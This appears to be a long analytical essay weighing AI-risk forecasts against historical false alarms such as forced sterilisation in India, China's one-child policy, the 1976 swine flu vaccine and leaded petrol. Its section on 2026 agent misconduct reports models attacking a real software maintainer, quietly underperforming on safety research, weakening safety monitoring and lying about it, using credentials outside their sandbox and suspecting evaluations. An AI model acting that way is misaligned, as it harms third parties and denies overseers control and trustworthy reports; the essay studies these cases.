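The November change followed a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times the old speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It also means their own model was wrong, since less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now see a 35% to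 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A result to which a model gave such a low probability is a reason to doubt both the model and the result. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. He thinks Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He distrusts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their answers imply a gain of about 1.3 times.

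Tadepalli also points out that METR measured only how AI speeds up research on AI. A system could be excellent at that and still lack the data to master medicine or war. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The evidence for 2027 is therefore real, but much less precise than the dates the team derived from it.

### Misconduct by AI agents in 2026

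Besides forecasting how capable AI systems will become, the people giving warnings expect these systems to deceive their makers and resist oversight. In 2026, companies and governments published several cases of such behaviour.

In July the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to the institute's October report, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. No harm resulted. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had no part in the test. The model attacked as often as before, although it often said such an attack would be harmful when researchers asked it separately. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

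In November OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then gave it matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as ordinary research to improve AI. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to refuse many of them openly. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

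In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The Astra case resembles an episode in *AI 2027*. In the scenario's September 2027, researchers find that a model does better on some alignment tasks when they add noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its mind to sabotage the work. Astra, a real model, was underperforming on safety research about a year before that date. The motives differ, however, because the fictional model is protecting its own goals, while Astra's drop in performance accompanied doubts that many people would share.

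The scenario was too optimistic about public misbehaviour by chatbots. It forecast that late 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's chatbot declared its love for a journalist and Google's told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample, though users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour.

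These cases show that AI agents sometimes deceive people and work around oversight, which the warnings forecast and many people once thought fanciful. They do not show how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of tasks in which agents behaved well. Nor do they show that such behaviour leads to catastrophe. In every case the agents were doing work people had given them, and their actions can be explained without supposing a secret plan.

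### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares count such incidents, from blackmail in tests to chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions, as evidence that training gives AI systems strange drives of their own. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that some, like Hitler, do far worse. They argue that a "human drives" theory, in which AI picks up human faults from human writing, explains the incidents better. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI, that companies have made chatbots far more obedient since the first GPT model by finding and correcting faults, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had not predicted that today's AI would be so easy to make friendly.

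S.K., a LessWrong user who reposted the essay with comments, gives two replies. One is that some AI behaviour is not human, such as an older ChatGPT model's fixation on spirals, which it urged users to post about. The other is that if AI systems have the same drives as people, keeping them safe may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. The second reply is better, because a human motive such as ambition would be enough to make a powerful system dangerous. Barnett and colleagues would presumably say that most people are decent and that societies contain the rest, but no society has had to contain a person far more capable than everyone else in it.

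They also ask why, in millions of daily conversations, nobody catches an AI plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no present system could survive without people, so none has a reason to try. That may be true, but it is the kind of answer they complain about, because it treats good behaviour by weak systems as no evidence against the warnings.

What happens after engineers correct a fault might distinguish the two theories. If AI has ordinary human failings, correction should mostly work, but if it has hidden goals, misconduct should disappear in tests and continue elsewhere. The tests so far fit both theories. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. That looks like the steady repair that Barnett and colleagues expect. But in 96% of cases in a British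 government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove hidden goals, because people also behave better when they think an inspector is watching. It does, however, make good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour outside tests, and incidents in ordinary use more informative.

### Why matching events isn't enough

A forecast can match events for decades and still be wrong about what drives them. Von Foerster's population curve stayed close to the real totals for more than thirty years, even though it assumed that growth speeds up as the population rises, which stopped being true in the 1960s.

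The forecasts of explosive AI progress make a similar assumption, that better AI will speed up the research that improves AI. High test scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the explosion is coming, and a better check is whether AI is speeding up research. In METR's randomized trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. Later, according to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's technical staff reported that their coding speed had doubled, at the median. By November 2026, METR's estimate implied a 1.7-fold speedup in AI progress as a whole.

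If those figures are sound, the feedback in AI research is getting stronger, whereas the feedback in von Foerster's model had already faded. But the figures come from different methods and groups of people, and Tadepalli's objections apply to the last of them. Past data may also show no sign of a coming limit. Population growth stopped following von Foerster's curve because couples chose to have fewer children, and a shortage of chips, electricity or useful data could similarly slow AI.

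### What would count against the warnings, and when

The *AI 2027* team named several signs to watch by the end of 2026. If the world were keeping pace with the scenario, the leading AI company would have revenue of $55 billion a year by then. Anthropic had about $65 billion by September, according to Todd. Progress is far behind the scenario on another sign, METR's measure of the longest programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, timed by how long a skilled person needs. At the scenario's pace, this would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. Todd expects about six hours, more than four doublings short. The team chose this measure even though it warned that the measure would become harder to use as AI improved.

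Lifland and colleagues made the next forecast that can be checked. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If it has not arrived by then and nobody has slowed down, that will count clearly against them. The condition could make the forecast hard to judge, because many company heads now say they want a slower pace, and the team might argue after a modest delay that the forecast never applied. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028, which is so close to a coin toss that neither outcome would count much against it.

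Other forecasts have later dates. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the American government would start its own project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this as still open, along with his forecast of an "intelligence explosion" between 2027 and 2029. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call him wrong about that before 2043. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date.

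Nearly all of these dates are for when AI will reach a given capability. None of the forecasts specifies how rarely AI agents would have to misbehave, or how long that would have to last, before the forecasters considered the systems safe. The people giving these warnings could fix that now, for example by agreeing on a rate of serious misconduct in ordinary use that would reassure them if it held through 2028 while the systems grew more capable. Barnett and colleagues could likewise name the rate that would worry them.

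## What does it cost to act on a false alarm or ignore a true one?

John Gribbin and Paul Ehrlich both said that their warnings would do good even if they turned out to be wrong. Whether that is true matters because governments have to respond to a warning before anyone knows if it is sound. They may act on a false alarm or ignore a sound warning until the harm occurs. Governments that acted on the fear of overpopulation did enormous harm.

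### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. The Emergency lasted 21 months. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, report that the government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77, mostly men. That equalled about 8% of the couples in which the woman was aged 15 to 44.

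Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government post, drove the campaign. The central government gave each state a target, and the states passed quotas to doctors, teachers and policemen, who could lose their pay if they fell short. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *India*, people needed a sterilisation certificate to renew a driving or rickshaw licence, and police picked up poor men at railway stations and bus stops. When villagers at Narkadih, in Uttar Pradesh, attacked the police who had come for them, the police shot 13 people dead. An official inquiry after the Emergency received 548 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people, according to The Luminary. The government recorded 1,774 deaths from botched operations.

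Foreign donors knew much of this. *Controlling Passions* (2008), by the historian Matthew Connelly, quotes a Swedish official who accepted that the stories of young unmarried men dragged to the operating table were often true. The official advised against compulsion but recommended "civilized and gentle pressure". Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, flew to Delhi to offer support and wrote that India was "at long last" dealing with its population problem. The World Bank, Sweden and the International Planned Parenthood Federation decided to give more money.

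The campaign also damaged its own cause. Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and in the states where sterilisations had risen most, her party lost 141 of 142 seats. The following year, doctors performed only a tenth as many sterilisations. Pelras and Renk compared children born after the Emergency with their older siblings. They estimate that in a state where half the sterilisations were in excess of what the central government had considered achievable, the younger children were 34% less likely to receive the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Across the whole country, an effect of that size would mean about six million fewer vaccinated children. They think the most likely reason is that parents no longer trusted the health service.

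### How much of this did Ehrlich cause?

The dates don't fit well with Pessimists Archive's claim that the Indian government's adoption of Ehrlich's ideas led to forced sterilisation. India included birth control in its first five-year plan, in the early 1950s, and the Ford Foundation, an American charity, began paying for much of the work in 1959. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson read a study which claimed that paying poor people to be sterilised or fitted with a contraceptive coil would do 250 times as much for economic development as other aid. He then withheld food from India, although famine threatened.

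The Indian government introduced cash payments for sterilisation in 1966. The historian Gyan Prakash writes in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* that people in drought-stricken Bihar went to sterilisation camps because they needed the money. In 1967 the health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet rejected the proposal. All this happened before *The Population Bomb* went on sale in May 1968.

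Ehrlich did support the minister's idea. He wrote in the book that the United States should have pressed India to carry it out and offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Demsas thinks the tribute to Ehrlich in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* should have mentioned his support. Ehrlich told Smithsonian magazine that he did not consider himself responsible for the abuses, and he never advocated police shootings or operations on bachelors. But no government could sterilise every father of a large family without using force on those who refused.

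Ehrlich's influence on American funding for family planning abroad is also less clear than it looks. Connelly writes that Ehrlich's book made population control a national issue and that funding then rose sharply. In 1969 Congress raised the foreign family planning budget to $50 million, twenty times what it had been three years earlier. Most of that rise must have had other causes, since it began in 1966 and Ehrlich became famous only when he appeared on television in 1970. The book may have had more to do with the next doubling of the budget, in 1971.

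The Emergency campaign would probably have gone ahead in much the same way without Ehrlich. It relied on Indian officials who had been counting sterilisations for a decade, on Sanjay Gandhi's ambition and on the suspension of civil liberties. The broader scare, which Ehrlich joined and amplified, deserves more of the blame. It led officials to believe they were fighting a war. Asoka Mehta, the Indian planning minister in the late 1960s, spoke of a war and accepted that "some will get hurt". The scare also gave foreign donors a reason to overlook what they knew about the campaign.

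The population scare also achieved little that gentler methods could not have. Connelly reports that family planning programmes of every kind account for at most about a quarter of the worldwide fall in births since the 1950s. Birth rates also fell dramatically in Brazil, Algeria and Turkey, where governments made little effort to lower them.

### China's one-child policy

China began forcing people to have fewer children a decade before the one-child policy. In the 1970s, officials set minimum ages for marriage, required four years between births, and allowed couples two children in towns and three in the countryside. They tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Births fell from nearly six per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1980. Whyte, Wang and Cai calculate in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that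 at least 70% of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy started.

China's leaders went further because they wanted income per person to grow faster. Much of the scientific case came from Song Jian, a missile scientist who had read *The Limits to Growth* and similar Western work. China already had about a billion people, and his group calculated that it should ideally have 700 million or fewer by 2080, which would require women to have close to one child each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) traces the policy's central ideas to the Club of Rome, the international group that had commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. But in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) she writes that Song altered the club's work "boldly and arbitrarily". The American modellers had published scenarios for the whole world, and Song used their method to set a target for one country.

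Enforcement of China's one-child policy was at its worst in 1983, when doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and fitted 17.8 million contraceptive coils. Yet Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, points out that Chinese women were having more children in 1990 than in 1980. He cites a study showing that a two-child limit, with marriage at 25 or later, could have met the government's target of fewer than 1.2 billion people in 2000.

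Chinese officials say that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Researchers working for the government drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The gap between the line and the real birth rate came to 338 million births. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and counted from 1980 instead of 1970. The line implied 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. Whyte, Wang and Cai looked at 16 countries that had birth rates like China's in 1970 and no compulsory limits, and found that their average had fallen to 22.0. They don't estimate how many births the policy did prevent.

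There is little sign that Ehrlich's book influenced the one-child policy, but he approved of it. ChinaFile's *A Brutality Born of Helplessness* (2015) reports that he tweeted "GIBBERING INSANITY" when China announced in October 2015 that it would allow couples two children.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

Most false alarms do far less damage. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every new strain that American health officials knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would rather "gamble on the side of caution".

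Officials stopped the programme in December, after doctors had vaccinated about 40 million people and some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Hansen and Tickner report 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December, and later counts found several hundred cases and about 30 deaths. The epidemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner accept the warning as one of only four real false alarms among the 88 cases they studied. More than 4,100 people sued, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

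Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what officials knew, but they describe a better option that the officials barely discussed. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease showed signs of spreading. Others thought distributing it would take too long at that point. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 an epidemic arrived when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses. But nearly all the medical harm of 1976 came from the injections, and storing the vaccine would have avoided it.

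### Leaded petrol, a missed warning

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a compound of lead, a well-known poison, to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive became delirious and died. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied poisonous gases, warned in 1925 that lead from exhausts would harm people so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research, which the government left largely to the industry.

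The United States began to remove lead from petrol only in the 1970s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful amounts of lead in their blood as young children. They estimated the total loss at 824 million IQ points, about 2.6 for each person in the country. Some of that lead came from paint and pipes, but petrol was the main source for the most exposed generations.

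Officials have more reason to fear a false alarm than a missed warning, even when the missed warning does more harm. People paralysed by the flu vaccine knew what had harmed them and could sue, but nobody can tell which children would have scored three points higher on an IQ test without leaded petrol.

### Gribbin's defence

When BackStory asked Gribbin about *The Jupiter Effect*, he pointed out that Los Angeles will have a big earthquake sometime. He said that if he and Plagemann frightened people into putting up stronger buildings and keeping motorways off fault lines, those things "would be good for them, anyway". He and Plagemann had not told anyone to quit their job and run to the hills.

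His defence holds for measures that are worth taking even if the warning is false. Strong buildings in Los Angeles are a clear example, because the danger there doesn't depend on the planets. But the ordinary danger already justifies such measures, and a false date adds only urgency. People also can't be relied on to take only sensible precautions. The Australian workman sold many of his possessions before the planets gathered.

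Ehrlich made the same defence when he wrote that his programme would leave people better fed and housed even if his forecast was wrong. He was right about voluntary contraception and schooling for girls, which women wanted for their own reasons. Only preventing a catastrophe could justify forced sterilisation, if anything could.

### A rule for precautions

For measures that are not worth taking anyway, the chance that the warning is true matters. A simple rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

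p × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that the precaution would avert if the harm were on its way, and C is the full cost of the precaution, including its side effects. Dividing both sides by L gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays for itself, C / L.

Suppose a chemical industry might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The government could inspect the plants for $10 million, which would avert a tenth of the loss, or close them at a cost of $20 billion, which would avert four-fifths.

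| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $10 million | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| Closing the plants | $20 billion | $80 billion | 25% |

If warnings of this kind come true 2% of the time, as Laplace's rule estimates from the 48 failed climate forecasts, inspections are worth $200 million, or twenty times their cost. Closing the plants is worth $1.6 billion but costs $20 billion. If the figure is instead the 58% from Mazur's health warnings, closing them is worth about $46 billion and the government should do it. A poor record of past warnings is therefore a good argument against drastic measures but a weak one against cheap measures.

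The rule supports the American government's decision to buy vaccine in 1976. The epidemic of 1968 had cost about $3.9 billion and killed some 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have averted half the cost of a similar epidemic, spending $135 million on it made sense if the probability of an epidemic was above about 7%, and the experts thought it was much higher.

India's forced sterilisations would fail the rule even if Ehrlich had been right about the famine. The people the famine threatened were already alive, so L was close to zero. The rule also has a serious gap, because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them or whether they agreed. Most people would object to forcing an operation on a man even if the total gains outweighed the losses.

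### What if the loss is immense?

The rule gives strange results when the loss is vast. If eight billion lives are worth $1 million each, far less than American agencies assume when they write safety regulations, human extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would be worth $8 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts future generations. If the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Critics object that this reasoning would let anyone demand almost any sacrifice by telling a story in which everybody dies.

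Eliezer Yudkowsky himself gave this problem its usual name, Pascal's mugging, in 2007. He imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can make the number as large as he likes, so the rule seems to require his victim to pay.

One reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000, because a healthy man ignores a chance that small of dying within a day. This rule justifies refusing the mugger, but any such limit is arbitrary, and it fails when small risks add up. If a million factories each had a one in 100,000 chance of exploding, ignoring the risk at each one would mean accepting about ten explosions.

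A better reply is that a precaution may also have a tiny chance of causing disaster. Paying the mugger might encourage a worse one. Halting AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might delay a drug that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. When nobody has evidence about whether a measure raises or lowers the chance of disaster by one in a million, multiplying that change by an immense loss gives a huge number that could be positive or negative. Evidence about the size and direction of the effect solves this problem.

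Yudkowsky and most others who fear AI deny that they are relying on tiny probabilities, and even the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. A 5% risk is too high for the danger itself to be a Pascal's mugging, but the case for a remedy can still be one. A petition or a small research grant might lower the risk by one part in a million, and its supporters would then be multiplying an immense loss by a guess at a tiny probability.

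### Applying the rule to AI

The least burdensome proposal is to make companies report serious incidents, which would take some staff time and cause some embarrassment. It also passes Gribbin's test, because even Barnett and colleagues rely on engineers to find and fix faults, and engineers can't fix faults that other companies hide. Pilots in the United States have reported near misses to a system run by NASA since 1976, and those reports are useful even to people who don't think aircraft threaten civilization.

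Outside testing costs more, and the tests can do damage, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Testing is still easy to justify if catastrophe is unlikely, because testers also look for ordinary dangers such as help with hacking. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would cost even more. The companies could keep selling their existing models during the wait, so they would lose some growth but not most of their revenue.

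The two sides disagree most about a general halt. Pessimists Archive called the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause "ethically ruinous" because it would kill people whom AI-designed drugs might have saved, but did not estimate how many. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tries to weigh such gains against the risk of extinction. In his model, people who care mainly about income accept very different risks depending on how much they value extra wealth, but if AI also halved death rates, most of them would accept about a one-in-four chance of extinction. Yudkowsky thinks any delay is a small loss, because the alternative is that everyone dies.

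About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year halt would make AI start saving lives a year later, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Each percentage point of risk then equals 80 million expected deaths. The table shows how much the halt would have to reduce the risk to save as many lives as it loses, and compares that with the total risk by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, where the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%.

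| Lives AI would save each year | Reduction needed (percentage points) | Share of the sceptics' risk | Share of the worried group's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 | 10% | 0.06% |
| 10 million | 0.125 | More than all of it | 0.6% |
| 60 million (every death) | 0.75 | More than all of it | 4% |

The worried group should favour a halt even if AI would abolish death, as long as the halt removed 4% of the danger. The sceptics should oppose a halt unless AI's benefits are modest and the halt is very effective. The table leaves out money and future generations, whom the worried group would include.

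The comparison of costs also depends on whether a halt would reduce the danger at all, and neither side has good evidence about that. A year's halt would help if researchers used it to learn how to control AI systems. It would help much less if one country stopped while another carried on, as the Trump administration expects China to do. Enforcing a halt could also be dangerous. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to destroy unauthorised data centres by air strike, but if one nuclear power struck another's territory, it could start a war that kills billions.

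The tools for a pause that AI company employees requested in *Pacing the Frontier* resemble the vaccine stockpile of 1976. Developing them, including ways to check that other countries had stopped too, would cost very little compared with a halt, so it would be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe were much lower. But, as with the stockpile, governments might wait for a clear sign of danger and then have too little time to act if AI advanced as fast as the signers fear.
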